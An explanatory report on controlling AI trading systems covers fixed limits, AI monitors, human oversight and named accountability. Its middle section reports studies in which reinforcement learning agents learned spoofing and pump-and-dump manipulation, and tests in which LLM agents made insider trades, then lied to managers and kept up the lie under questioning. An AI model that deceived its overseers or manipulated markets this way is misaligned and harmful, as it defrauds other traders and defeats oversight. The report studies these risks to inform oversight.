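# Can AI trading systems be controlled by other AI models, by human oversight, or by making a named person responsible?

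## What AI does in trading and what it means to control it

In an AI trading system, a learned model makes decisions about prices, orders or positions, or supplies inputs to those decisions. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use such systems in markets for shares, bonds and currencies, mostly as parts of larger software that already trades with little human help. There are three common proposals for controlling them: other AI models could watch them, people could oversee them, or the law could hold a named person in the firm responsible for how the firm builds and uses them. Judging these proposals requires knowing what the AI does in a trade, how much freedom firms give it, and what "control" would mean.

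### Orders and the programs that place them

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of a share, bond or currency. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so as to mislead others about supply or demand. It is hard to spot because traders often cancel orders for honest reasons.

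Unfilled limit orders make up the order book, with buyers on one side and sellers on the other, ranked by price. If the highest bid is £9.99 and the lowest asking price is £10.01, the two-pence gap is the spread. A large market order moves the price because it uses up the best-priced orders and then trades with worse-priced ones.

A market maker is a firm that quotes a buying price and a selling price at the same time. It earns the difference between them, called the spread, when both sides trade, and it loses money when the price moves against whatever it holds between the two trades.

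An execution algorithm is a program that splits one large order into many small ones so that the order moves the price less. A pension fund might use one to buy 500,000 shares by the end of the day. One common design tries to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of the day's trades, with bigger trades counting for more. The algorithm buys more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, so it needs a forecast of how busy the market will be.

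Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets the details of orders with little or no human intervention. The program doesn't have to use AI. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) reports in *AI in Trading* (2026) that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. So people had largely stopped handling individual orders before AI was introduced, and some of the worries about "handing trading to machines" are about a change that happened years ago.

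### Where AI sits in a trade

FMSB, an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, sorts current uses into support tools, inputs and system logic. A support tool never interacts with the market. For example, a language model might read a client's chat message and draft the trade ticket. An input is a number that feeds a larger system, such as the volume forecast in the VWAP algorithm above, where ordinary code still splits and schedules the order. Practitioners mention this use most often. In system logic, the AI chooses the action, as when a smart order router decides which exchange should receive each order. Each decision is simple, but the router makes a large number of them very quickly.

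One system can contain several of these. FMSB describes a currency dealer whose language models turn news and central bank statements into a signal of market sentiment. Other models use that signal to predict prices and trading costs. A model trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the dealer's prices and the timing of its orders. Before the dealer sends an order, checks that don't use AI compare it with limits on size, price and position.

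FMSB treats inputs as the milder case because an input informs the trading system without directly determining what it does. This is formally right, but a forecast that other software acts on automatically has much the same effect as a decision. If the volume model forecasts that 40% of the day's trading will happen in the next ten minutes, the VWAP code will try to buy 200,000 of the 500,000 shares in that time. The main protection therefore comes from any checks on the code's orders before they reach the market.

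### What the models learn to do

The techniques differ in what developers train the model to achieve, and this affects what can be done to control it.

In supervised learning, developers show a model past cases with the right answers and adjust it until its predictions come close to those answers. The volume forecast is a typical example. The model has no goal in the market, and the firm can see how large any error in the forecast was as soon as the ten minutes are over.

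Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, so that the system finds its own way to a high score. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a survey of the research, give the standard objective. Training looks for the policy, meaning the rule that maps each situation to an action, with the largest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In trading, the reward is typically some version of the return divided by volatility. A gain of 1% then earns a reward of 0.5 when volatility is 2%, but only 0.25 when volatility is 4%, so the system learns to take smaller positions in volatile markets. Developers chose to include volatility in the formula, but it leaves out market abuse law and the losses of other traders. They have to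 write such things into the reward or enforce them from outside, because training selects only for the score.

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks in several steps. In trading, these tools give it access to market data and order entry. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. Neither stage has to involve profit. The firm gives the agent a trading goal later, in a written instruction, and the agent might then read the news, query prices, run a calculation and enter an order. A firm can inspect the reward in a reinforcement learning system, but the nearest equivalent for an LLM agent is this instruction, and only testing can show how the model will interpret it in unusual market conditions.

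### How much autonomy firms allow

In February 2026 FMSB reported that no firm it knew of ran market-facing AI with full autonomy. The models are parts of larger systems and are surrounded by non-AI control layers, and human traders make the final decision on when to intervene. FMSB's members did not expect to hand supervision over to AI in the near term. FMSB also understood that nobody was using generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly.

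FMSB is an industry body, and here it is relaying what its members say about themselves. Their claim of "no full autonomy" could be true of a system in which no person looks at any single order, provided that someone can step in. In one of the review's illustrative cases, two dealers deploy reinforcement learning agents that set their own bond quotes with limited human input. FMSB concedes that this level of autonomy would make it hard to say how a firm should test the system, or whether its controls are reasonably designed.

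The most recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. It presents the results of the fourth survey of firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The same share used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within set rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year.

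These results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, and the respondents include insurers and other firms for which trading may be a sideline. Percentages of firms also give a small lender the same weight as a global bank, although ten respondents have 62% of the AI systems that matter most to their owners, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A count of "agents" may also leave out a reinforcement learning router that has run for years.

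Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous in the previous survey, from November 2024. The new 2% is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show whether the fully autonomous share has changed.

Statements from the largest trading houses are consistent with the survey. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report of 13 November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

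Private investors may be the first to go further. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and consumers will soon have agents acting for them. A bank has a risk department to oversee its trading model. When a broker lets a customer connect an agent to an account, only the broker and the customer can check what the agent does before it reaches the market, and the customer probably bought the agent to spend less time watching the account.

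Working traders say autonomous trading is far away, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). By contrast, Aldridge and colleagues describe agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act toward goals with little human direction, as already reshaping financial markets. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sees autonomous trading moving from prototype to early deployment, but thinks the most plausible near-term outcome is "bounded autonomy", with agents as supervised assistants and tightly constrained execution modules.

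Researchers and traders disagree partly because researchers read papers about prototypes, while traders look at what their compliance departments allow them to use. The word "autonomy" causes more confusion, because it can mean that no human can intervene, which is true almost nowhere, or that no human chooses the individual order, which has been true of much of the market since before the present wave of AI. Evidence from late 2026 favours the traders on the narrower question of whether LLM agents decide trades at large institutions, though nearly all of it comes from the firms themselves. It also describes what firms permit, which they can change much faster than they can build new controls.

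### What control means

In this report, control means the ability to prevent, detect, stop and correct a system's unwanted behaviour in time to matter.

In the pension fund example, a faulty data feed might send the same block of trades twice, so that the model forecasts far too much volume and the algorithm starts buying the 500,000 shares much too fast. Prevention would be a check that rejects the duplicate data, or a cap on how quickly the algorithm may buy. Detection means that a person or a system notices the pace. Stopping means cancelling the open orders and sending no new ones. Correction, which people often forget, means that someone decides what to do with any shares the fund bought too early and at prices its own buying pushed up, repairs the feed, and judges when the algorithm can safely run again.

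The meaning of "in time to matter" depends on the failure. In this case, it means within seconds or minutes. A manipulative pattern of orders might take weeks to show, and catching it then is still useful, although the traders on the other side have already lost money.

A firm can have one of these abilities and lack the rest. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 65% said they could halt an agent immediately. Only 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents, and 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery together. EY is a consultancy with an interest in finding such gaps, and the survey covers far more than finance, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is still believable, because an off switch is easy to install but useless unless someone knows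 when to press it.

Control is also different from explanation, which is one of several things people offer in its place. A firm can cap the orders of a model that nobody understands, and it can fully explain a model's losses a month later without having been able to prevent them. FMSB argues that firms should put less effort into interpreting complex models and more into monitoring their outputs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records firms saying at meetings in late 2025 that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for the more complex models. Firms have an obvious interest in that conclusion, since explaining models is expensive. It is still sound for price forecasts, which can be checked against the market within minutes. It is less convincing for conduct, because a cancelled order looks the same whatever its purpose was, and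 anyone who monitors only outputs has to infer the purpose from a pattern.

Complying with a rule is not enough either. A policy can lead to control, but many firms evidently have policies without much control. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. *AI trong ngành tài chính*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, adds that controls were fewest for conduct toward customers and markets, which includes preventing price manipulation.

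In a joint statement of October 2026, which Legal 500 summarises, the FCA and three other British regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Assigning responsibility changes the agent's behaviour only if the prospect of liability leads someone to build or watch the agent differently. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the case for naming a responsible person depends on the answer.

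All of this concerns one firm and its own system. A proposal can succeed inside every firm and still leave the market exposed, because each firm can cancel only its own orders. Several systems, each within its limits, might sell at the same time, or settle into tacit collusion, keeping profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Members of a Bank of England advisory group thought that failures could be correlated between firms even where the underlying models differ, according to the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank has been testing how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

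### The three answers as claims

Firms had to control those who trade on their behalf long before AI. According to Legal 500's summary, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that watches over financial stability, said in November 2026 that AI agents were a new age of delegation, but that delegation itself was old, as was the risk that a delegate's aims differ from the principal's. Each of the three answers predicts that a particular way of managing a delegate still works when the delegate is a machine, and each needs to be stated so that it could be shown to be false.

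Supervision by AI uses a monitor model, an AI model that checks another system's behaviour and can flag or block it. The monitor can recognise unwanted trading that simple limits let through, early and reliably enough for the firm to stop the trading before most of the harm is done.

To succeed, an AI monitor must catch failures its designers had not prepared it for, raise few enough false alarms that the firm leaves it switched on, and keep working when the system it watches breaks down. FMSB lists AI inside the control layer among the changes that could create new or heightened risks for the whole market.

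Under human oversight, people either must approve each action before the AI trading system takes it (a human in the loop) or can halt a system that otherwise acts by itself (a human on the loop). These people can tell when the system is going wrong, and they have the time, information and authority to step in before it does harm.

The evidence for this has to be interventions that came in time and improved on what the system would have done alone. A log full of approvals is not enough. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that firms can rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Her doubt does not settle whether a human on the loop would do better.

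When the law requires a named person to be responsible for developing, approving or using an algorithm, the firm changes what it does before anything goes wrong. Because that person has something to lose, the firm prevents, catches or repairs failures that it otherwise would not have.

FMSB already recommends that every market-facing agent have an owner for its code and a business owner for its use and risk. Making named people responsible controls AI trading systems if firms under such a rule have fewer or smaller failures than they would have had without it. A fine or ban after a failure is evidence of control only to the extent that it changes how that firm or others run their systems.

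This report assumes that a firm already has fixed limits and a kill switch, and judges each of the three methods by what it adds to them. Fixed limits are simple rules outside the model that block an order or position above a set size, price or loss. A kill switch cancels all open orders and stops new ones. A method controls a trading system in the weak sense if it supplies at least one of the four parts of control against a failure that the limits miss. It controls the system in the strong sense if it makes the system safe to run with no other safeguards. People who say that AI trading "can be controlled" by monitors, human oversight or accountability usually have evidence for the weak sense but talk as if they had shown the strong one.

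## How a single AI trading system can go wrong

A trading system can do serious harm while staying within its fixed limits, though the evidence for this is uneven. A thought experiment suggests that a tiny change in prices could flip a system's signal from buy to sell. In simulated markets, trading systems have learned forbidden strategies because they were profitable. In staged tests, language models acting as traders have broken rules and then given false accounts of what they did.

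### A signal that flips

The thought experiment comes from *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech at the University of Exeter by Jonathan Hall, the Bank of England committee member who later described AI agents as a new age of delegation. Hall imagined a trading system named "Val". Val is a value trader: it estimates what an asset should be worth, buys when the market price is below that estimate and sells when it is above.

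Hall builds Val in stages. Developers start with a deep neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of adjustable weights. They train it on all past price changes and all machine-readable economic data until it is in effect a simulation of the market. Then they add risk measures and stop-loss limits, because a trader, unlike a simple forecaster, has to take account of its own losses. Finally, people compare pairs of decisions that Val proposes and pick the better one, and training adjusts Val's reward to fit their choices. Hall points out that, as a result of this last step, nobody knows exactly what Val's reward is.

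Hall divides what can go wrong into model failure, where the model doesn't do what its developers asked, and model misspecification, where it does what they asked but the request turns out to have been a mistake. His example of model failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 researchers found that they could change the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network would then label the animal a gibbon with extreme confidence. Hall asks whether a trading model could fail in the same way, with a tiny change in market prices, accidental or deliberate, abruptly shifting its signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

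A much simplified model shows how small changes in many inputs can add up to reverse a trading signal. Suppose the signal is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A total above 0 means buy, and a total below −0.4 means strong sell. The total starts at +0.5. Each input then moves by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total. This is a small move if inputs normally move by around 1 in a day. Each input lowers the total by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.5. The system starts selling heavily, although no single input looks unusual.

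The panda example is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about bad luck, because the researchers chose pixel changes that all pushed the result the same way. If the 1,000 inputs each moved by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel, the total would typically shift by about 0.03, and the signal would stay at buy. A deliberate attack is harder in a market than on a photograph, since moving prices takes real orders and real money. An accidental error becomes more plausible when the inputs stop moving independently, as in a crisis, when one piece of news can shift hundreds of prices at once.

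Hall's other worry about Val is that a crisis can create conditions its training data didn't cover. He imagines a long calm period in which Val beats human traders, so investors move their capital to it and the humans leave the market. Then conditions change. His precedent is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders, which almost collapsed after the Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998. Its risk calculations used data that didn't go back as far as the turbulence of 1987. Developers can let a model keep learning as conditions change, but then it may overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

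Anyone looking at the photograph can see that the network is wrong, because people can recognise a panda, but nobody can see what a bond is worth by looking at a thousand prices. Hall thinks it would be extremely difficult for a person to tell whether a sudden shift in the signal came from an error or from important information hidden in the pattern of prices. Suppose Val has been buying government bonds all morning and starts selling them at 11:02, with nothing in the news. Val might be malfunctioning, or it might have picked up early signs of a bad inflation figure. The firm pays for Val because it finds patterns that people miss, so its most valuable signals can look as strange to its supervisor as its mistakes.

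Waiting to see who was right doesn't help much. Unlike a volume forecast, a claim that a bond is 5% too expensive might take months to prove right or wrong, because supply and demand can keep the price away from fair value that long. Explanations of the model are also of limited use. Hall notes that one simplified interpretation can fit several subtly different networks, so an explanation might describe Val well on ordinary days and still fail to predict the flip.

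Hall said he was describing future risks, not anything he saw in the market in 2024. He cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money, which found that most of their machine learning was simple regression rather than neural networks. He believed firms used deep learning to look for new signals and then put those signals into more predictable programs. Val therefore shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. It is well established that neural networks can be unstable in this way, but whether the instability would survive in a trading system that combines several models and smooths their outputs is a guess.

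### A forbidden strategy that pays

A misspecified system has a working model but the wrong goal. The people who build an execution algorithm want it to buy cheaply without misleading anyone, but they may reward it only for buying cheaply.

Suppose a reinforcement learning agent has to buy 10,000 shares that start at £10.00 each. It loses one point of reward for every pound it spends on fees or pays above £10.00 a share. If it simply buys the shares in batches, its own purchases push the price up and it pays £10.03 on average. That adds £300 to the bill, so its reward is −300 before fees.

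Early in training the agent tries actions more or less at random. In one trial it places an order to sell 50,000 shares at £10.05, a little above the market. Other traders see what looks like a large seller, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The agent buys its 10,000 shares at an average of £10.01 and then cancels the sell order. This time the extra cost is £100, and the fees for placing and cancelling the order are £5, so the reward is −105.

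Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, turns such experience into a number for each action *a* in each situation *s*. When an action has only one possible outcome, the formula is

Q(s, a) = R + γV(s′)

R and γ are the reward and discount factor from before, with γ equal to 1 because the task is so short. The next situation is s′, and V is the best total reward the agent can expect from there. Placing the fake sell order costs £2.50 immediately and leads to a situation worth −102.50, so its value is −105. Buying straight away has a value of −300. As training continues, the agent increasingly chooses the action with the higher value. The fake order earns nothing itself, but its value includes the benefit of the cheap purchase that comes later. The calculation leaves out the false impression the order made on other traders.

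The strategy is risky because somebody might accept the sell order before the agent cancels it. The agent would then have sold 50,000 shares on behalf of a client who wanted to buy. If that costs a further £1,000 and happens with probability *p*, the expected reward is −105 − 1,000*p*, which is better than −300 as long as *p* is below 19.5%. Ordinary trading losses may therefore not be enough to discourage the agent.

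Developers could prevent this particular trick by letting the agent send only buy orders. They can't restrict a market maker in the same way, since it has to quote prices for both buying and selling.

An agent can learn to deceive other traders with fake orders only where those traders react to its orders. In a replay of recorded trading, the other orders are fixed, so a fake order doesn't affect them. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains its agent in ABIDES, a simulator in which many programmed traders share an order book, because such a simulation includes the agent's own effect on the market. This makes the training more realistic, but it also makes it possible for the agent to learn to deceive the simulated traders.

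Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used ABIDES to test whether an agent would discover spoofing by itself. The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded toward a private estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand that bought shares, placed bids just below the best bid, waited for the fast traders to push the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the bids. Byrd then trained a neural network to recognise this pattern in sequences of 20 actions and give each sequence a score between 0 and 1.

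Byrd then replaced the program with a Q-learning agent. Its reward was the profit from closing a position, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. Nothing in its training steered it toward spoofing. Each version trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program written by hand | $517 | 0.000 |
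| Learning agent that could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing program with fixed rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Learning agent that could also place and cancel waiting bids | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| The same agent, with a penalty for high spoofing scores | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The agent's profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its bids. The score of 0.755 is an average over all the sizes. The agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks probably happened when other traders accepted its fake bids.

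Other traders lost far more than the agent gained. In the version in the table, the ten fast traders lost a total of about $7 million a day, and the agent collected less than 1% of it. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, whom the fast ones could no longer exploit. If the agent were rewarded only for its own profit, its reward for a given profit would be the same whether the fast traders lost $7 million or nothing.

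The penalised agent in the last row shows that developers can restore part of the missing goal if they have something that recognises the bad behaviour. But the fast traders, excluding the one closest to the exchange, still each lost about $86,000 a day, compared with less than $1,800 when the agent couldn't place waiting bids. The agent may have found a way to exploit them that didn't look like Byrd's original spoofer. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behaviour it recognises.

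Several conditions in the experiment made spoofing easier. The fast traders reacted to the order book and never learned that someone was fooling them. The agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs took at least 21 microseconds. Byrd had also checked in advance that the agent could spoof profitably with the actions available to it. The study shows that a learning agent that seeks only profit will spoof when a market makes spoofing profitable.

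Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave their agent less help. At each of 21 steps it simply chose how much to buy or sell, and it had to finish with no shares. In their simulated market, a trade of size *v* moves the price by

θ|v|^δ

with δ equal to 0.1, so large trades move the price by much less than their size would suggest. Twenty purchases of one unit each move it by 20θ in total, whereas one purchase of 20 units moves it by only about 1.35θ. A trader can exploit this by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling everything near the top. After 500 practice rounds the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the last one, which is a pump-and-dump. One detail of the reward decided the direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of one term, the agent sold first and bought back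 at the end.

The researchers also varied the amount of random price movement. At a moderate level, the agent made money and did better than a method that knew the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters from data. When they used a level estimated from Microsoft's share price in 2018, neither the agent nor a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs.

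In other studies of learned manipulation, researchers built more of the manipulation into the model or its training. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and pinging (sending small orders to find out what other traders are planning). According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, that model defined the manipulative actions in advance, and the learner only learned when they were profitable. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a generative model that learned to make spoofing look like legitimate market making. Byrd, describing what appears to be the same work, explains that the researchers trained the spoofer against a detector, so disguise was part of its task.

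A sceptic can reasonably object that all of these are simplified markets. Real trading firms would change their programs after a few bad days, and the Microsoft result suggests that chance movements in a real share price can outweigh the profit from manipulation.

But spoofing must pay in real markets, since people get caught doing it. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange and 16 cases that the American derivatives regulator filed and resolved in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. The Microsoft result also concerns a different trick, which relies on how trades move prices rather than on how other traders read the order book.

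An agent can also learn to spoof before it trades live, because a firm that trains an execution agent in a simulator deploys it with whatever behavior it learned there. Researchers train agents for honest execution in ABIDES, the same simulator in which Byrd's agent learned to spoof. Fake orders may earn the firm less in the real market than in the simulator, but they still give other traders a false picture of supply and demand.

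The simulations support the claim that an agent can learn spoofing in training if it can place and cancel orders, other traders react to those orders, and the reward counts only money. They provide very little evidence about how often this would happen. Whether it would legally count as spoofing is a separate problem, because the American definition depends on intent.

### A broken rule and a false report

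An LLM agent can make a forbidden trade and then give a false explanation for it. The usual test is insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public doesn't have. The firm instructs the agent to make money within the rules. The agent finds a tip about an unannounced merger in its messages, buys the shares, and then has to tell its manager why. The order and the report are separate outputs of the same model, and nothing in the software forces the report to match the reasoning behind the order. The agent can write that market trends looked favourable, and the report is harder to challenge if they did.

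The best-known version of this test dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. They put it under pressure to perform and gave it a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip and hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to do either. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its behaviour is little evidence of how current systems behave. The experiment still matters because it showed that a model could behave this way without being trained to, and because other researchers have reused the scenario.

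Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the insider-trading scenario on seven models with public weights, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The agent manages a firm's portfolio and receives a public recommendation to hold a share and private information about an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade, writes a report, and then answers when its manager asks directly whether it knew of the merger. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five situations, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times for each model, and another AI model judged the results.

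Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. When they did, they misreported the reason 90.8% of the time, and 96.5% of those that misreported kept up the story when the manager asked. Together, these figures imply that 31.0% of all runs ended in a forbidden trade and a lie that the agent maintained when questioned. Making the trade was evidently a harder step for the agents than lying about it afterwards.

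Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, which helps to distinguish a lie from confusion. In one run, Llama 3.1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to reply "without revealing that I acted on improper information". It then told the manager that its algorithms had detected strong upward potential.

The results were worse when three agents divided the job, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one making the decision. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs and kept up the lie in 62.2%, which rose to 87% when the firm's survival was at stake. A firm would still regard such a team as a single trading system, and might well have split the work in the hope that the agents would check each other.

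None of these seven models was a leading model in 2026. The evidence on stronger models is less direct because it concerns other kinds of rules and lies.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave four newer models $100,000 of simulated money and a set of trading rules modelled on those of real markets. One rule forbade trades after the price had moved by more than a set percentage in a day, and another forbade selling shares on the day of purchase. A separate program checked every order. GPT-6 Astra broke such rules in 8.0% of the orders it submitted, Claude Fable in 11.5% and Kimi K3 in 11.8%. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. The standard prompt left out a few facts that some of the checks relied on, so not every breach was the model's fault. But when the researchers supplied those facts in a smaller comparison, the program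 still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's, counting every kind of rejection.

The prompt also seemed to matter. Astra's orders failed the checks 14.6% of the time when its prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% of the time when it described a conservative one. The price paths also differed between the two, so this wasn't a matched comparison.

An older model in the same research, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, far beyond the permitted 10%, and then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at that price. It added, "The order complies with all regulatory constraints." This doesn't look like concealment, because the model had just written down the fact that proved its claim false. More likely it had the rule available and failed to apply it. A compliance officer who reads only the final claim can't tell whether it came from deception or confusion,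 and the firm would need to respond differently to each.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of misreporting by leading models, covering 28 professional fields, including financial compliance. It uses 1,532 tasks in two versions. In the neutral version, the agent just does the job. The other version adds pressure, a reward, a conflict between goals, or an opportunity to cheat because nobody checks properly. A typical lie is to claim that a download succeeded when the tool has returned a file-not-found message. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

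All nine models misreported more often in the second version. On long tasks with several stages, the rate of misreporting rose from 1.5% to 47.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.1% to 99.6% for Grok 4.5, and from 58.3% to 83.3% for Claude Opus 5. DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) had earlier tested 38 models in *The Secret Agenda* and found that every model family lied when lying helped it reach its goal, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

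Other evidence is more reassuring. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lawful tasks in a simulated market. The only conduct alerts came from orders that traded against the model's own orders, not from spoofing patterns. Sonnet also refused all 240 requests to design a spoofing strategy.

One objection is that researchers induced these lies by planting a tip and threatening the firm with ruin. Some of the results support this. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 1.5% in neutral conditions, and a firm could try to keep its agent in such conditions. Onyame and colleagues' results also imply that single agents with ethical instructions kept up the lie in only about 9% of runs, even when the firm's survival was at stake.

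That defence has problems, though. *DecepEval* uses pressures that a trading desk has on a normal day, such as a deadline, a ranking, or a reviewer who checks only that all the attachments are there. Claude Opus 5 misreported in more than half of the long tasks without any added pressure. The low figure of 9% is for agents working alone. With the same ethical instructions and the same threat to the firm, teams of three kept up the lie in 80% of runs.

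Even a 9% rate would be high for a crime. A large bank advises companies on mergers, so an agent with access to its messages might come across inside information 50 times a year. At 9%, the agent would make four or five insider trades a year and file a false explanation for each. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate in a live trading system. If FMSB is right that no firm used generative AI to trade directly in early 2026, there was no such system to measure at that time.

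Even less research has been done on the wider damage. *ReguSim* fixes its prices in advance, so a bad order can't move its market or hurt another trader. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading systems built on language models, found no study that measures how far one compromised agent can move a market where other such agents trade.

The rates in these tests also depend heavily on training. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, and the share of single-agent runs that ended in a sustained lie fell from 31% to 16%. It fell to 6% with a second stage, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's answers. A firm could therefore choose or train a model that lies much less, but it would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier updated the model, because a result for one version is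 weak evidence about the next.

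## Fixed limits and kill switches

Fixed limits work well against a system that trades far too much, but badly against one that does something forbidden in small amounts. They require no human judgement while an order is being sent, and they work the same way whether the order came from a person, an old program or a neural network.

### One order through the checks

Suppose the pension fund's algorithm is partway through buying its 500,000 shares. The market price is £10.00, and the next order is for 2,000 shares at £10.02. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), better known as RTS 6, lists the checks this order has to pass before it reaches an exchange. Britain copied the text into its own law when it left the EU.

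A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the market. If the market price is £10 and the firm sets the collar at 5%, its algorithm can bid anything from £9.50 to £10.50. A bid of £10.02 passes, but if a misplaced decimal point turns it into £100.20, the collar blocks it. A collar that only checks orders one by one moves with the market, so a runaway buyer could push the price up by 1% ten times in a row, a total rise of 10.5%, without bidding more than 1% above the latest price. RTS 6 therefore requires collars that apply over a period of time as well as to each order.

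The next limits are caps on the number of shares in an order and on its value. Firms need both because share prices differ so much. A cap of 10,000 shares allows an order worth £100,000 if the share costs £10, but £5 million if it costs £500. A value cap of £100,000 would block the £5 million order, but on its own it would allow an order for ten million shares at a penny each.

A thousand orders for 2,000 shares each would all pass these checks, so RTS 6 also limits how many messages a firm can send to place, change or cancel orders. An execution throttle counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

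Then there is the position limit. For a purchase, a sound version of the check is

h + o + q ≤ L

where h is what the firm already holds, o is what its open buy orders would add, q is the new order and L is the limit. Say the algorithm has bought 480,000 shares, has open orders for 15,000, and may not go above 500,000. The order for 2,000 shares brings the total to 497,000 and passes. An order for 10,000 would bring it to 505,000, so the check blocks it. If the firm forgot to count open orders, the total would look like 490,000 and the order would go through. RTS 6 makes firms count every order as soon as they send it.

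The limit of 500,000 in this example is what the client asked for. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to apply size limits both to the whole order (the parent) and to the slices an algorithm cuts it into (the children). Firms should also add up the slices, so that a program stuck in a loop can't buy more than the parent order allows.

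A loss limit halts a system once it has lost a set amount, so it acts later than the other checks. It also depends on market prices to measure the loss, and a system that keeps buying and pushes the price up will show a paper profit until it tries to sell.

An order that passes the firm's own checks goes through a second set at the exchange. Under the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, trading venues run their own price collars and caps on order size. ESMA tells firms not to rely on these controls alone. An exchange sees only the orders that reach it, so an excessive position spread over ten exchanges can look modest to each of them.

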